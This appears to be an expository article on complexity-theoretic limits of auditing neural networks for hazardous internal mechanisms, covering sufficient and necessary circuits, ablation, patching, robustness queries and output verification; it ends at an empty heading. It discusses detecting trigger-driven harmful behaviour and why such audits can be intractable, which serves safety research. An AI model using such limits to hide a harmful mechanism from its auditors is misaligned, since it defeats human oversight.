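# Complexity-Theoretic Limits on Auditing Neural Networks for Hazardous Internal Mechanisms

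## Audits, circuits and computational difficulty

An audit for hazardous internal mechanisms examines a neural network's computation as well as its outputs. A hazardous mechanism is a part of that computation that produces harmful behaviour on some inputs. An auditor who can read every weight and record every intermediate value has all the information needed, but may not have enough time to work out whether the network contains such a mechanism. Computational complexity theory measures this difficulty by classifying problems according to the resources any method needs to solve them. It applies once the auditor has stated an audit query, which is a precise question about a network with a defined input and a defined correct answer.

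### Networks and circuits

Most of the theory concerns the multi-layer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network that also forms a component of transformers, the design behind current language models. It consists of units, also called neurons, in successive layers. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by weights, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and applies a simple function to the sum. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, write the rule for layer i as

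h_i = f_i(h_{i-1} W_i + b_i),

where h_0 is the input, W_i holds the weights and b_i the biases. In every layer but the last, f_i is the function ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer outputs 1 if its sum is zero or more, and 0 otherwise.

A small network illustrates the terms that follow. It has three binary inputs (a, b and c), two hidden units (p and q) and one output unit. Unit p copies a. Unit q computes ReLU(b + c − 1), which is 1 only when b and c are both 1. The output unit computes p + q − 1 and applies the step function. The network therefore outputs 1 when a is 1 or when b and c are both 1. In this example, an output of 1 represents a harmful behaviour.

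A circuit is a subset of a network's units, with the connections among them, and its size is the number of units. A sufficient circuit reproduces the network's output when everything else is removed. On the input a = b = c = 1, the circuits {a, p, output} and {b, c, q, output} are both sufficient. Both are also minimal, meaning that no unit can be dropped, but only the first is minimum, meaning that no sufficient circuit has fewer units. The circuit {a, b, p, output} is quasi-minimal, meaning that it is sufficient and has at least one known unit, here a, whose removal makes it insufficient. It is not minimal, because b does nothing in it. The whole network is always a sufficient circuit for itself, so searching for one is informative only if the auditor limits its size or requires some form of minimality.

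These circuits pass a local test, in which the answer must hold on given inputs, whereas in a global query it must hold on every possible input. The circuit {a, p, output} is not globally sufficient, because it outputs 0 when a = 0 and b = c = 1, while the network outputs 1. Only the complete set of six units is globally sufficient in this network.

Ablation removes a unit's activation, usually by setting it to zero. When a = b = c = 1, ablating p leaves the output at 1, because q still keeps it there. Ablating both p and q gives 0 on every input. Patching replaces a unit's activation with the one it had on another input. If the auditor runs the network on a = b = c = 0 and sets p to the value it takes when a = 1, the output flips from 0 to 1, which shows that p can cause the behaviour in that context.

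Zero-ablation and patching can lead to different conclusions about the same unit. If a unit's activation stays near 5 on all ordinary inputs, setting it to zero puts the rest of the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) reports that this criticism of zero-ablation led to interest in patching, but adds that removing units may still be justified in some cases.

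### What an auditor may want

One aim of an audit is to find the mechanism behind a behaviour. The corresponding yes/no question is whether, given a network, an input and a number u, there is a circuit of at most u units that produces the same output as the network on that input. An auditor wants the circuit itself, but a fast method for finding such circuits would also answer the yes/no question quickly. A proof that the yes/no question is hard therefore shows that the search is hard too.

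Another aim is to show that an intervention removes the behaviour, and finding a sufficient circuit does not show this. In the example, ablating p breaks the circuit {a, p, output} but leaves the network as harmful as before on a = b = c = 1. Adolfi and colleagues therefore separate queries about what breaks a circuit in isolation from queries about what breaks the behaviour of the whole network.

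An auditor may also want to prove that no input produces the behaviour. Checking every input is easy in the example, which has only eight, but a network that takes 50 yes/no values has 2^50 possible inputs.

### Running time and complexity classes

A 50-unit network has 2^50 subsets of units, each of which is a candidate circuit. The table compares a method that takes n^2 steps with one that takes 2^n steps, on a machine that performs a billion steps per second.

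| n | n^2 steps | Time | 2^n steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 microseconds | 1,024 | 1 microsecond |
| 50 | 2,500 | 2.5 microseconds | 1.13 × 10^15 | 13 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10 microseconds | 1.27 × 10^30 | 40 trillion years |

Faster hardware changes little in the last column. A machine a thousand times as fast handles only about ten more units in the same time.

A method runs in polynomial time if it takes at most a constant multiple of n^c steps, where n is the size of the input and c is fixed. For example, checking whether any two of n guests at a party share a birthday by comparing every pair takes about n^2/2 comparisons. Complexity theorists call yes/no problems with such methods tractable, and write P for the class of these problems. Running a network on one input also takes polynomial time, since it requires about one multiplication per weight.

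NP is the class of problems whose yes answers have short evidence that can be checked quickly. Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity blog, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Anyone can check a proposed group by looking up its 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find one that is significantly faster than trying every group. A small circuit that is sufficient on one input is the same kind of evidence, because the auditor can run the circuit and the network on that input and compare the outputs. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as everything in NP, and NP-complete problems are the NP-hard problems that are also in NP.

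In coNP problems, the "no" answers have short evidence. For example, the claim that no 300 Facebook users are all friends with each other can be refuted by finding one such group. If the claim is true, though, nobody knows a kind of short proof that would work for every friendship network. The claim that no input triggers a harmful output has the same form, because a single input that triggers one refutes it.

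The second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Sigma-2-p, contains problems of the form "is there an A such that for all B". One example is whether a moderator can delete 100 accounts so that no group of 300 mutual friends remains. A proposed list of 100 accounts is not enough to prove that the answer is yes, because checking the list means answering a coNP question about the remaining accounts. An auditor who asks for a set of units whose ablation removes a behaviour on every possible input is asking a question of the same form. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) defines the class equivalently as the problems that a nondeterministic polynomial-time algorithm could solve if it could get the answer to any NP question in a single step.

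The class #P covers counting the solutions to a problem when each solution can be checked quickly. Counting can be hard even when finding one solution is easy. Suppose that a manager has n workers and n jobs and knows who can do which job. Finding one complete assignment takes polynomial time, but counting all of them is #P-complete. The count equals the permanent of the table of who can do what, and Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that computing the permanent is #P-complete even for tables of zeros and ones. As Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), every problem in the polynomial hierarchy reduces to #P, and nobody knows whether #P functions can be computed in polynomial time.

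The remaining two notions measure difficulty more finely. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) if some method solves it in time f(k) times a polynomial in the input size, where k is a chosen quantity such as the size of the solution. The function f may grow very quickly, but it depends only on k. For example, suppose a host wants to leave out at most k guests so that no two of the rest are on bad terms. The host picks any quarrelling pair. At least one of the two must be left out, so the host tries each option in a separate branch. Each branch repeats this with any quarrelling pair that remains, stopping after k removals. There are at most 2^k branches, each needing a polynomial amount of work. With 1,000 guests and k = 10, that is at most 1,024 branches.

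W[1]-hard problems probably have no fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) algorithm for the chosen quantity, k. The standard example is finding k guests at a party who all know each other. Checking every group takes about n^k steps for n guests, and 1,000 guests contain about 2.6 × 10^23 groups of ten. For an auditor, k might be the depth of the network, the width of its layers or the size of the circuit. An FPT result means that the running time stays manageable while k is small, however large the rest of the network is, whereas a W[1]-hardness result means that a small k is probably not enough to keep it manageable.

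### Reductions

Nearly all proofs of hardness work by reduction. A reduction from problem X to problem Y is a polynomial-time procedure that turns each instance of X into an instance of Y, so that a solution to the Y instance gives a solution to the X instance. A fast method for Y would then give a fast method for X. For example, suppose the problem is to determine whether a party includes k people who all know each other. The reduction creates a new list in which two people count as acquainted exactly when they were strangers at the party. The party has k mutual acquaintances if and only if the new list has k mutual strangers, so a fast method for finding mutual strangers would also find mutual acquaintances.

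To show that an audit query is hard, a researcher reduces a known hard problem to it. Adolfi and colleagues do this by converting any friendship network into a perceptron that has a small sufficient circuit exactly when the friendship network has a large enough group of mutual friends. In a reduction that shows W[1]-hardness, the parameter of the new instance must also depend only on the old parameter, not on the size of the input.

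If an auditor can reduce an audit query to a well-studied NP-complete problem, they can try existing solvers for that problem. This is one reason it matters whether a query is NP-complete or complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, since queries of the second kind probably have no such direct reduction.

### What a hardness theorem establishes

If an audit query is NP-hard and P is not equal to NP, no method can answer it correctly in polynomial time on every network. This limit covers methods not yet invented, including any that a more capable AI auditor might use. Adolfi and colleagues stress that it applies whether people or machines carry out the method.

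The theorem does not show that any particular network is hard to audit. Complexity describes how running time grows over an infinite family of instances. For one fixed network and one fixed yes/no question, a program could simply print the correct answer, so the difficulty lies in knowing which answer is correct. An NP-hard query could be easy on almost every network that people train, or hard on all the large ones. Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis by arguing that researchers still know little about the space of interpretability problems, so it is reasonable to ask first which queries can be solved without extra assumptions. That leaves open how closely trained networks resemble the worst cases.

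NP-hardness also doesn't mean that a problem needs 2^n steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a stronger conjecture, that every method for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula built from clauses of three variables can be made true. OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, and Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave a second refutation. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the exponent of OpenAI's method as roughly n log log n / √(log n), which grows slightly more slowly than n. In the same article, Fortnow adds that the method gives nothing new for many other NP problems, such as finding the shortest tour through a list of cities.

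This has no practical effect on the table above. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the version of the algorithm that reaches this bound tries all the possibilities on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer can store. The theory is affected more, because many published lower bounds assumed the hypothesis. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, recover many of these bounds, with slightly smaller exponents, from an older and weaker conjecture that the new algorithms do not refute.

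NP-hardness rests on P ≠ NP and W[1]-hardness on FPT ≠ W[1], not on the refuted Exponential Time Hypothesis. Because that hypothesis implies FPT ≠ W[1], its refutation removed one argument for FPT ≠ W[1], but Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, still treats it as the field's standard assumption, with a role like that of P ≠ NP.

P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow called it the biggest open problem in mathematics. The November 2026 proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart, does not settle it. Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that most computer scientists believe P ≠ NP. They disagree about how near a proof is. Fortnow does not expect a person or a machine to find one within a lifetime, while Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, wrote in late November that he felt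 for the first time that one was not far off.

Decades of failed attempts to find fast algorithms for NP-complete problems are some evidence that P ≠ NP, but in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch gives more weight to the fact that a fast algorithm for one such problem would yield fast algorithms for everything in NP. After the events of October 2026, it would be rash to treat any such conjecture as certain. Resolving whether P equals NP would not settle how hard audits are in practice. Computational Complexity notes that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, and that P ≠ NP is compatible with programs that do well on the instances people care about.

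### From input features to internal circuits

The study of interpretability as a set of computational problems began with explanations in terms of a network's inputs. Barceló and colleagues considered three problems: finding the smallest change to an input that reverses the network's decision, finding the smallest set of the input's features that guarantees the decision, and counting the ways to fill in unspecified features that lead to a positive decision. For multi-layer perceptrons these problems are NP-complete, Sigma-2-p-complete and #P-complete respectively, while for a perceptron without hidden layers the first two take only polynomial time. None of these problems concerns the units inside the network, and Bernardo Subercaseaux, a coauthor, named queries about internal circuits as an open problem that same year. Some early work studied circuits, but in abstract biological networks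 modelled as general graphs. In 2024 Adolfi and colleagues defined local and global versions of the search for small sufficient circuits in perceptrons and proved the first hardness results for it. Their 2025 paper extended the analysis to ablation, patching, necessary units and counting, and identified some weaker queries that remain tractable.

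## Which neurons suffice, and which must be removed

Adolfi and colleagues (2025) build their circuit queries from a single template. An auditor supplies a perceptron M, whose output on input x is M(x), and asks for a set of units that meets some local or global condition. In a bounded query, the set can have at most u units, while in an optimisation query the auditor seeks the smallest such set. The queries differ mainly in whether the auditor runs the chosen units alone, removes them or overwrites their activations.

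One small network can illustrate all of these queries. It has one binary input t, three hidden units (g, h and r) and one output unit. Each hidden unit copies t. The output unit computes

g + h + r/2 − 1

and outputs 1 if the result is zero or more. An output of 1 again represents harmful behaviour, so t acts as a trigger. When t = 1 the sum is 1.5 and the network outputs 1. When t = 0 the sum is −1 and the network outputs 0. Either g or h is enough to produce the harmful output, because 1 − 1 = 0. The unit r is not enough, because 0.5 − 1 is negative. Removing the input or output unit would change the behaviour trivially, so only hidden units count as candidates for removal or overwriting in what follows.

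### Sufficient circuits

Given M, x and u, the bounded sufficient-circuit query asks for a circuit C such that

|C| ≤ u and C(x) = M(x).

The global version requires C(x) = M(x) for every x. An auditor would use this query to find units that can produce a behaviour on their own. The smallest such circuit is also the shortest description of a mechanism for the behaviour.

In the example, with t = 1 and u = 3, the two answers are {t, g, output} and {t, h, output}. Both are minimal and minimum. They are also globally sufficient, since each outputs 0 when t = 0. An auditor who stops after finding one has a correct account of how the network can produce the harmful output, but does not know about the other.

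Removing several units from a circuit at once can leave it sufficient even when removing any single unit would break it, so "minimal" needs a careful definition. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of a network that combines the outputs of six components by XOR, an operation that gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. For inputs x1 and x2, the components compute x2, x1, x1, x1 XOR x2, x1 XOR x2, and 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs x2. The first three components form a sufficient circuit, and removing any one of them breaks it. But removing both copies of x1 leaves a single component that still computes x2. A search that deletes one component at a time would stop at these three. Adolfi and colleagues' formal definition avoids this problem by counting a circuit as minimal only if removing any one or more of its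 units breaks it.

### Ablation and clamping

The ablation query asks which units the behaviour depends on in the whole network. Write M∖S for the network without the units in S. The local query asks for a set S of at most u units such that

(M∖S)(x) ≠ M(x),

where M∖S must still contain a path from input to output. In the example with t = 1, no single ablation has any effect. Without g the sum is 0.5, without h it is also 0.5, and without r it is 1. The smallest set that works is {g, h}, which leaves −0.5. An auditor who ablated the hidden units one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered.

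The global version requires the output to change on every input, which an auditor usually does not want. If outputs are 0 or 1, every harmless output would have to become harmful. In the example, no set qualifies, because the output stays at 0 when t = 0 whatever the auditor removes. It is more useful to look for a set S such that M∖S outputs 0 on every input, and {g, h} is such a set.

Clamping fixes the activations of the chosen units at a value v, whatever input they receive. The query is to find at most u units whose clamping changes the output. With t = 1 and v = 0, the auditor must clamp both g and h to stop the harmful output. With t = 0 and v = 1, clamping g alone produces it. An auditor could therefore use clamping to find units that someone with access to the activations could use to switch a behaviour on, but switching it off may require clamping additional units.

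### Patching

For the patching query, the auditor records the network's activations on a source input y, then runs the network on x with a set S of hidden units fixed to their activations on y. The goal is to find an S of at most u units that makes the output equal to M(y). The local version requires this for a given set of inputs x, and the global version for every x.

The number of units the auditor must patch again depends on the direction. Patching g is enough to carry the harmful output from t = 1 into a run with t = 0, but the auditor must patch both g and h to carry the harmless output from t = 0 into a run with t = 1. A patching experiment that transfers harmful activations can therefore show that a unit can cause a behaviour without showing that removing the unit would stop it.

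If y is a harmless input, the global patching query comes close to what an auditor wants from an intervention, because the goal is to find units whose patching forces the harmless output on every input. In the example, giving g and h the activations they have at t = 0 does this. If the network also does useful work, the auditor would need a further condition to protect that work.

### Necessary circuits

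A necessary circuit is a set S of at most u units that has at least one unit in common with every sufficient circuit:

S ∩ C ≠ ∅ for every sufficient circuit C.

A member of S need not belong to every sufficient circuit. In the example, no hidden unit belongs to both {t, g, output} and {t, h, output}, but {g, h} contains a unit from each and is the smallest set of hidden units that does. Without the restriction to hidden units, the output unit would be a necessary circuit by itself, because every sufficient circuit contains it. The hardness proof also uses only hidden units.

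Every local necessary circuit S is an ablation set, because the network that remains after removing S shares no unit with S and so cannot be sufficient. The converse fails when some units inhibit others. If r had a weight of −1 in the example instead of 1/2, the sum with t = 1 would be 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, and the network would still output 1. Removing g would bring the sum to −1 and stop the harmful output. But {t, h, output} would still be a sufficient circuit, and removing both g and r would bring the harmful output back. An auditor who wants a fix to survive later changes to the network, such as further training that weakens r, has reason to look for a necessary circuit instead of an ablation set.

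The global version gives less protection than its name suggests. It requires only that S share at least one unit with every circuit that is sufficient on all inputs. In the earlier network, which outputs 1 when a = 1 or when b = c = 1, the only such circuit is the full set of six units. The unit q is therefore a global necessary circuit by itself, yet without q the network still outputs 1 whenever a = 1.

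### Robustness

The robustness query reverses the ablation query. The auditor names a set H of units and a number k, and asks whether

(M∖S)(x) = M(x) for every S ⊆ H with |S| ≤ k.

The global version requires this for every x. A "yes" means that removing up to k units from H cannot stop the behaviour, so any successful intervention in H must remove more than k. The same query could test a safeguard, since a "yes" would mean that damage to k units does not disable it. In the example, with H = {g, h, r} and t = 1, the answer is yes for k = 1 and no for k = 2. When H is the whole network, the largest k for which the answer is yes is one less than the size of the smallest ablation set.

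### From groups of friends to small circuits

Adolfi and colleagues prove that the bounded sufficient-circuit query is hard by a reduction from CLIQUE, the problem of deciding whether a friendship network contains k people who are all friends with each other. Any network with fewer than k(k − 1)/2 friendships can be answered "no" at once. For the others, the reduction builds a perceptron with four layers:

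- one input unit, with the input set to 1
- a person unit for each person, which copies the input
- a friendship unit for each pair of friends, which receives the values of both person units with weight 1 and has a bias of −1
- one output unit, which receives every friendship unit with weight 1 and has a bias of −k(k − 1)/2.

All other weights are zero. (The original proof uses an output bias higher by one, because it counts a sum of exactly zero as an output of 0.) A friendship unit has the value 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 if the circuit contains both of its person units, and 0 otherwise. The output unit therefore outputs 1 exactly when at least k(k − 1)/2 friendship units are active. The size limit in the new query is

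u = k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2.

For example, let Ann, Ben and Cara all be friends, let Dan be friends only with Cara, and let k = 3. The perceptron has 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10 units, and the limit u is 8. On input 1, all four friendship units are active, the final sum is 4 − 3 = 1, and the output is 1. Removing Dan's unit and the Cara–Dan unit leaves eight units and a final sum of 3 − 3 = 0, so the output is still 1. These eight units are the small sufficient circuit, and the people whose units remain, Ann, Ben and Cara, are the group of three friends.

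Now suppose that the four friendships form a square: Ann–Ben, Ben–Cara, Cara–Dan and Dan–Ann. The perceptron has the same number of units and the same output, but no three people are all friends with each other. Any three of these friendships involve all four people, so a circuit that outputs 1 needs at least 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 units, which is over the limit.

To prove the general case, first suppose that the friendship network contains k mutual friends. Their k person units, the k(k − 1)/2 friendship units between them, the input and the output form a sufficient circuit of size u. Conversely, suppose that a sufficient circuit has at most u units. It must contain the input, the output and at least k(k − 1)/2 active friendship units, which leaves room for at most k person units. A group of k people has at most k(k − 1)/2 friendships, and a smaller group cannot have that many. The circuit must therefore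 contain exactly k person units, and those k people must all be friends with one another.

The perceptron has two more units than there are people and friendships combined, so building it takes polynomial time. A fast method for finding small sufficient circuits would then solve CLIQUE quickly, and P would equal NP. The construction has one input, one output and four layers, so keeping networks shallow does not remove the difficulty. Adolfi and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from choosing among exponentially many subsets of units, not from features of the input.

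*NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that minimising the number of hidden units is NP-hard for every fixed number of inputs and outputs, including a single input. This result concerns designing the smallest network rather than finding the smallest part of an existing one.

### Why the global query is harder

The local sufficient-circuit query is in NP because an auditor can check a proposed circuit on one input in polynomial time. The query is also NP-hard, by the reduction from CLIQUE, so it is NP-complete.

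The same reduction shows that the global query is NP-hard, because the perceptron has only one binary input, and on input 0 both the whole network and the small circuit output 0. For a network with n binary inputs, even an auditor who was given the right circuit would still have to verify that it agrees with the network on all 2^n input combinations. The query has the form "is there a circuit C such that for all x, C(x) = M(x)", which places it in Sigma-2-p.

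Adolfi and colleagues show that it is complete for that class by reducing from a problem about logical formulas that are true whatever the values of their variables. Each formula consists of terms joined by "or", and each term is true only when three conditions all hold. The problem is to decide whether at most k of the terms can be kept so that the formula is still always true. Checking a proposed selection is a coNP problem, since a single assignment of values that makes every kept term false would refute it.

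The reduction turns the formula into a perceptron with three units for each variable (an input, a copy and a negation) and two units for each term. One of the term's units checks its three conditions, and the other passes the result to the output only if a separate control unit is active. The control unit is active on every input only if the circuit keeps all the copies and negations, so the only way to save units is to drop whole terms. For a formula with n variables, the size limit is 3n + 2k + 2. The full perceptron outputs 1 on every input because the formula is always true. A circuit within the limit matches it on every input exactly when every input satisfies at least one of the terms the circuit keeps.

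An auditor can therefore use existing solvers for SAT, the general version of 3-SAT, on the local query. But the global query has no polynomial-time translation into SAT unless Sigma-2-p equals NP. Most researchers believe the two classes differ, though this is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

A global query can be easier than its local counterpart. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) studies sets of input features that are enough to fix a network's decision. Finding a smallest such set for one given input is Sigma-2-p-complete, but the problem becomes strictly easier when the set must work for all inputs. The local query already contains a "for all", because the decision must hold for every value of the remaining features. In the global case, only one sufficient set has no features that can be removed, which makes the search easier.

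### Circuits that fail outside the test data

Adolfi and colleagues argue that the gap between the local and global queries partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a simplified account of a network matches it on a dataset but fails on other inputs. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that the gap helps explain why auditors rely on local tests, not why circuits that pass those tests fail on other inputs.

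Even if P were equal to NP, which would make both queries easy, the illusions would remain. In the earlier network with inputs a, b and c, the smallest sufficient circuit for a = b = c = 1 was {a, p, output}, which fails when a = 0 and b = c = 1. An auditor with unlimited computing power would get the same circuit from the local query. The failure comes from using a query about one input to draw a conclusion about others.

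For the illusions, Adolfi and colleagues cite experiments by Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), reported in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. These experiments trained small two-layer transformers to match brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep, and then simplified the part of the second layer that determines which earlier bracket the model attends to. One method kept only the main directions of variation in that layer's internal vectors, and another replaced each vector with the centre of a cluster of similar ones. With as few as four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns seen in training. On new patterns, the original still did almost perfectly, but the simplified model often differed from it. Finding the main directions takes polynomial time, so computational hardness cannot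 explain this gap either.

A third simplification, which made the layer attend to only one bracket, used no data. It matched the original on new patterns but did slightly better on deeper nesting, so it also did not reliably predict what the original would do, though its error was in the opposite direction.

Hadad and colleagues tested this more directly by searching for circuits in image classifiers trained on handwritten digits, small photographs, traffic signs and runway images. They ran the same greedy search twice with different checks, removing one component at a time as long as the circuit still passed. One check compared the circuit with the network on sampled inputs. The other required a verification program to prove that their outputs stayed close for every input in a small region around the samples.

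Depending on the dataset, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits from the sampling version stayed faithful throughout the region. All of the verified circuits did, and they were only 2% to 26% larger on average. A simple search could therefore find faithful circuits of similar size once the test was strict enough. The verified version was much slower, taking between 3 and 50 minutes, while the sampling version took less than half a second on average.

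This fits part of Adolfi and colleagues' explanation, since the extra time was spent on the "for all" part of the question. But the experiment did not solve the Sigma-2-p-complete query, because it covered only small neighbourhoods of the input space and did not look for the smallest circuit. The percentages may make the sampled circuits look worse than they are in ordinary use, because a single bad input in the region counts as a failure.

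Whether a circuit is faithful also depends on how the auditor treats the units outside it. Hadad and colleagues tested circuits that the search had found with the other units set to zero or to their average values. Only 33% to 63% of these circuits stayed faithful when the other units could take any activations that inputs in the region produce.

Other researchers attribute such failures to the choice of test data. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports that methods for finding circuits generalise poorly to adversarial examples, and takes this as a sign of sensitivity to the dataset. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how networks change during training, blames the practice of validating explanations only on the distribution that produced them. It recommends testing explanations on inputs where the proposed mechanism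 should still work but competing shortcuts should not. An auditor can run that test without solving the global query, but passing it would not prove the circuit correct on every input.

### Results for every query

The table gives Adolfi and colleagues' results for each circuit query. "Open" marks questions they leave unresolved, and P means a polynomial-time method exists. The last column covers methods that get close to the optimum.

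| Query | Local | Global | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit, at most u units | NP-complete | Sigma-2-p-complete | Ruled out |
| Minimal sufficient circuit, at most u units | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Sigma-2-p | Open |
| Minimal sufficient circuit, any size | Open | Open | Not applicable |
| Quasi-minimal sufficient circuit, any size | P | Open | Not applicable |
| Ablation | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Sigma-2-p | Ruled out |
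| Clamping | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Sigma-2-p | Ruled out |
| Patching | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Sigma-2-p | Ruled out |
| Quasi-minimal patching, any size | P | Open | Not applicable |
| Necessary circuit | NP-hard, in Sigma-2-p | NP-hard, in Sigma-2-p | Ruled out |
| Robustness | coNP-complete | coNP-hard, in Pi-2-p | Open |
| Gnostic neurons | P | Open | Not applicable |

Gnostic neurons are units whose activation reaches a threshold on every input in one given set and stays below it on every input in another. Pi-2-p consists of the complements of the problems in Sigma-2-p and contains problems of the form "for all A, is there a B?"

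The necessary-circuit query is the only one in the table whose local version may lie above NP. Even for a single input, a proposed set must share a neuron with every sufficient circuit, and there may be exponentially many of those. It is not known whether the query is complete for Sigma-2-p, or whether the global versions of ablation, clamping and patching are. Adolfi and colleagues conjecture that the gap between local and global queries extends beyond sufficient circuits. However, their hardness proofs for these global queries use networks whose relevant units do not depend on the input, so having to cover every input adds no difficulty.

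The cells for minimal circuits of any size are open because deleting units one at a time may not produce a minimal circuit. A minimal circuit always exists, since an auditor could start with the whole network and keep deleting units until no further deletion leaves a sufficient circuit. But even when removing any single unit would break the circuit, removing several at once might leave it sufficient, and the number of possible deletions grows exponentially with the number of units.

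One of the less precise entries, global robustness, can be made exact. The query is coNP-hard, and it is in coNP because a "no" has short evidence: a set of at most k units and one input on which removing them changes the output. It is therefore coNP-complete. Unlike the query for sufficient circuits, it does not move to a higher class when the auditor asks about every input.

### Settling for a nearly smallest circuit

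An auditor may not need the smallest circuit, so Adolfi and colleagues also ask whether a fast method could find one nearly as small. If the smallest set that answers a query has OPT units, an additive approximation always returns a set of at most OPT + d units, for some fixed d, and a multiplicative approximation returns at most (1 + ε) × OPT units. A polynomial-time approximation scheme provides a multiplicative approximation for every ε above zero, although its running time may grow quickly as ε shrinks.

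For sufficient circuits, they prove that no such scheme exists unless P = NP. The proof reduces from minimum vertex cover, the problem of a host who wants to leave out as few guests as possible so that no two of the rest are on bad terms. The proof needs the convention that every unit kept in a circuit also keeps a working connection from the previous layer. Otherwise, some units in the construction would stay active through their biases alone, and the auditor could drop the units that represent guests.

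For local sufficient circuits, ruling out an approximation scheme also rules out fast approximation to within a fixed number of units. A fast method that always came within ten units of the minimum would yield a scheme, because that error is negligible when the smallest circuit has thousands of units, and when it has only a few, the auditor can try every circuit of that size. But the theorem does not exclude a fast method that always finds a circuit at most twice the minimum size.

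The results for interventions are stronger. For ablation, clamping and patching, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a set within any constant factor of the smallest, unless FPT = W[1]. The proofs reduce from minimum dominating set, the problem of choosing as few people as possible so that everyone else knows at least one of them. In the ablation proof, each person has an input unit and a check unit, and the check unit stays active only while the input units of that person and everyone they know are present. The output changes once every check unit is inactive, so the smallest ablation set is the same size as the smallest dominating set. For necessary circuits, a similar argument rules out a polynomial-time guarantee within any constant factor, unless P = NP.

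An auditor can run a sufficient circuit of 400 units to confirm that it reproduces the output, but cannot conclude that the mechanism is spread over 400 units, because a sufficient circuit of 40 may also exist. Similarly, ablating 400 units may stop a behaviour but damage the rest of the network more than necessary. If a fast method finds no ablation set of fewer than 100 units, that is weak evidence that the behaviour would survive every smaller ablation. The table leaves approximation open for robustness, but Adolfi and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no fast method can always estimate the largest safe k to within a fixed number of units.

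They also consider three ways in which a method might rely on luck:

- It always runs in polynomial time and is wrong on only a small number of instances.
- It always runs in polynomial time and gives the correct answer with high probability.
- It is always correct and runs in polynomial time with high probability.

They rule out all three for their hard queries, but only in a proof sketch that relies on additional, widely believed conjectures. In the first case, "small" refers to the number of instances, not their share. The result therefore does not exclude a method that fails on one network in a million, because such a method would still fail on exponentially many networks of each size.

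On a particular network, an auditor can sometimes prove that a circuit is close to the smallest. Hadad and colleagues do this with blocking sets, which are sets of units from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. In the example with hidden units g, h and r, {g, h} is a blocking set because no circuit can produce the harmful output without at least one of them. If the auditor has found several blocking sets, the smallest collection of units that includes at least one from each gives a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. Finding that collection is NP-complete, but existing solvers can often do it in practice.

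In their experiments, Hadad and colleagues searched for blocking sets of up to three units. In some runs, the greedy search found a circuit as large as the lower bound, which proves that it was the smallest. The method requires a faithfulness test that a passing circuit will still pass when units are added. Plain sufficiency does not meet this requirement when some units inhibit others, so they used a stricter test that covers both a region of inputs and the activations of the units outside the circuit. That test needs a verifier, and they note that current verifiers remain limited for state-of-the-art models.

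## Proving that a hazardous output or trigger is absent

An auditor who cannot find a hazardous mechanism may instead try to prove that the network never produces the hazardous output. The proof does not have to identify the units responsible, but it must cover every permitted input. A program that attempts this is called a verifier. It is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if it reaches an answer in every case.

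### Output verification

The auditor describes a set A of permitted inputs and a set B of hazardous outputs, each by linear inequalities. The query is whether

N(x) ∉ B for every x ∈ A.

In a robustness check, for example, A might contain every image whose pixels differ from those of a given photograph by at most 0.01, and B might contain the outputs that assign a different label.

A short list stating which ReLU units are active and which output zero is enough evidence to verify a violation. Once the list is fixed, each active unit passes on its sum unchanged, so the whole network is linear. Linear programming then takes polynomial time to find an input in A that fits the list and gives an output in B, or to show that none exists. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) used this method to close a gap in an influential 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues. Inputs are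 real numbers, and the 2017 proof did not show that a violating input can always be written with a reasonable number of digits. The linear programming argument implies that, if a violation exists, some violating input has only polynomially many digits.

The number of possible lists of active ReLU units doubles with every unit, and a proof of absence has to rule out all of them. Verifiers can often exclude many at once, but output verification is coNP-complete, so no kind of short proof works for every safe network unless NP equals coNP. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem stays this hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It also stays hard when the weights and biases are limited to zero, one negative number and one positive number.

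### Turning a formula into a network

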